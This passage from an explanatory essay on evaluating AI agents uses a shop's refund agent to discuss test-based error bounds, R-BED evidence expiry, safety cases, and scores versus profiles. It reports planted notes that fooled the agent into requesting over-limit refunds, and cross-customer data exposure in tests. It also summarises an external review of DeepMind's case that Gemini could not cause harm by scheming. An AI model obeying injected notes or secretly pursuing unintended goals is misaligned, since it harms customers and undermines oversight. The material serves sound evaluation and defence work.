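Even with no misses in the 60 cases, there could therefore still be 100 wrong refunds a year, half as many as before the employee joined. A single miss would have raised the bound to nearly 8%. The manager should decide before the test what miss rate she can tolerate, because that determines how many cases she needs.

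The cases also have to be independent. If she wrote ten requests and made six near-copies of each, and the copies always gave the same result, she would have only ten independent cases and a bound of about 26%.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Even a large test loses its value as the deployment drifts. Srivastava's R-BED, which stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, is a proposal for keeping such evidence up to date. The evaluator attaches each result to the exact configuration that produced it, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data. She gives the result a review date and, where needed, an expiry date. She also lists the components it depends on and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When someone changes a component, the consequence for the result depends on the size of the change:

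| Size of change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person checks that the result still holds | The result stands | The result stands |
| Minor | Evaluators repeat the test | A person checks the result | The result stands |
| Major | The result no longer counts | Evaluators repeat the test | A person checks the result |

A shop could then replace its model without repeating every test. For example, a drill that measures how fast staff respond to an alert might not depend on the model.

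Srivastava illustrates the method with invented figures for a refund agent much like this one. Before testing, the evaluators set a maximum of 10% each for the rate at which refunds above the limit succeed and the rate at which one customer can see another's data.

| Claim | Test result | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted note can't make the agent request a refund above the limit | 3 failures in 20 | – | Refuted |
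| The server rejects refunds above the limit | 0 failures in 25 | 13.7% | Unresolved |
| The same claim, with a new authorisation service | 0 failures in 60 | 6.0% | Supported |
| Customers can't see each other's data | 0 failures in 60 | 6.0% | Supported |
| No unauthorised refund succeeds in real use | No data | – | Unresolved |

The bound for 60 cases is 6% here instead of 5% because Srivastava uses a slightly more cautious interval. The new service stops the payments, though the notes can still fool the agent. The last claim is an absolute prohibition, so the rules forbid a full launch while it remains unresolved. They do allow a pilot with 5% of customer requests for 30 days, because tested safeguards outside the model block the dangerous actions. The 5% limit alone would not have been enough, because it makes harm rarer but doesn't prevent it. If the company makes a major change to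 the model, the test of the authorisation service becomes invalid and that claim returns to "unresolved".

Srivastava reports no empirical validation of R-BED. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether reviewers would agree on the statuses and whether teams could complete the records at a reasonable cost. Srivastava also acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

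One weakness of R-BED is that somebody has to judge whether a change is a patch, and small changes to a prompt can have large effects. An engineer could easily have called the July 2025 update to Grok a patch. In the refund example, the test of the authorisation service lists the prompt as merely relevant, so a patch to the prompt would have no effect on that test. Another weakness, which Srivastava notes, is that R-BED has no rule for small changes that add up.

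The 60 clean results may also be weaker evidence than they look. An authorisation service that applies a fixed rule will usually treat similar requests the same way, so 60 ordinary requests for $500 reveal little more than one does. The evaluator would learn more by splitting a refund into several small ones, changing the currency or using an older part of the payment system, the kind of route that led to the PocketOS deletion.

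### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It explains why the dated results in a register show that a deployment is safe, which the register alone doesn't do. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three parts: claims, arguments and evidence.

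The shop's main claim might be that a 30-day pilot with 5% of requests will lose less than $1,000 to wrong refunds. To support this, the shop could argue that the pilot will handle about 410 requests and the agent will get about eight of them wrong. The safeguards probably let through at most 5% of those errors, so on average fewer than one will succeed, and the payment service caps each refund at $200. The evidence is the test of the agent, the 60 planted cases and a test of the cap. Writing out the argument also reveals its assumptions, such as that the employee will be as careful during the pilot as during the test.

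*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that outsiders can use that structure to find gaps. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They could not tell whether "the model" included its memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted a justified limit on how long the argument would remain valid.

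The reviewers also challenged Google DeepMind's premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm under normal oversight. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million without any stealth. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so unpublished documents may answer some of their questions. Still, they could identify the weak premise only because the company had published it.

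Safety cases are harder to maintain for AI than for a reactor. Lee and colleagues point out that a customer may have no control over when a supplier updates a model, and sometimes gets no notice. The shop's argument would then rest on tests of a model it no longer uses. R-BED's expiry rules could address this problem, so safety cases and R-BED work better together than as alternatives.

A well-written case can also hide the fact that nobody understands it, especially if an AI wrote it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a deployment should have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, someone could ask the shop's manager what would happen to the number of wrong refunds if the employee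 went on holiday. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### One score or a profile

The manager's colleagues may not want to read a full argument, and might ask for a single safety score. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a *profile* instead, which keeps the results separate. Their template has six rows: the level at which someone is making a claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interactions with users, the scaffold, the context, and the range of deployments that the evidence supports. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. Adapted to the shop, a profile might look like this:

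| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong refund requests | 2% of a realistic mix |
| Wrong requests that get past both safeguards | 0 of 60, so probably below 5% |
| Exposure of other customers' data | 3 of 60 attempts succeeded |
| Time to pause the agent at night | 40 minutes in one drill |
| Harm from the refund policy itself | Not measured |

The main argument against a single score is that it lets a good result hide a bad one. If one agent scores 98 for accuracy, 95 for spending limits and 20 for privacy, its average is 71. It ranks above an agent that scores 70 on all three, even though it may be showing customers one another's addresses. Giving privacy more weight would reverse the order, and whoever calculates the score has to choose the weights. A single score also can't properly represent "not measured", because leaving an item out makes the agent look as if it had no such risk.

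But a single score has advantages. The manager has to make one decision, and if she has only a profile, she will weigh its rows in her head, where nobody can check her reasoning. A formula makes her weights public and applies them the same way every time. A buyer comparing 50 agents can't study 50 profiles closely, and a shop needs a common unit to choose between a better model and a better safeguard. A company can also evade scrutiny in a profile by entering "not measured" wherever it expects an embarrassing result. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their template doesn't prevent this, though they expect reviewers to notice when a broad claim lacks evidence.

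The shop can use different methods for different harms. It can add up the losses that have a natural price and use the total to compare improvements. For harms it is unwilling to trade for money, such as exposing customers' data, it can set limits in advance and refuse to launch if the agent exceeds any limit or if nobody has tested the agent against it. On the profile above, the privacy result alone would rule out a launch, however few refunds went wrong.

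Whether scores or profiles lead to better decisions is an open question, but an experiment could help answer it. Researchers could describe the same invented deployments, some with a serious flaw, to two groups of managers, giving one group scores and the other profiles. They would then count how many flawed deployments each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected.
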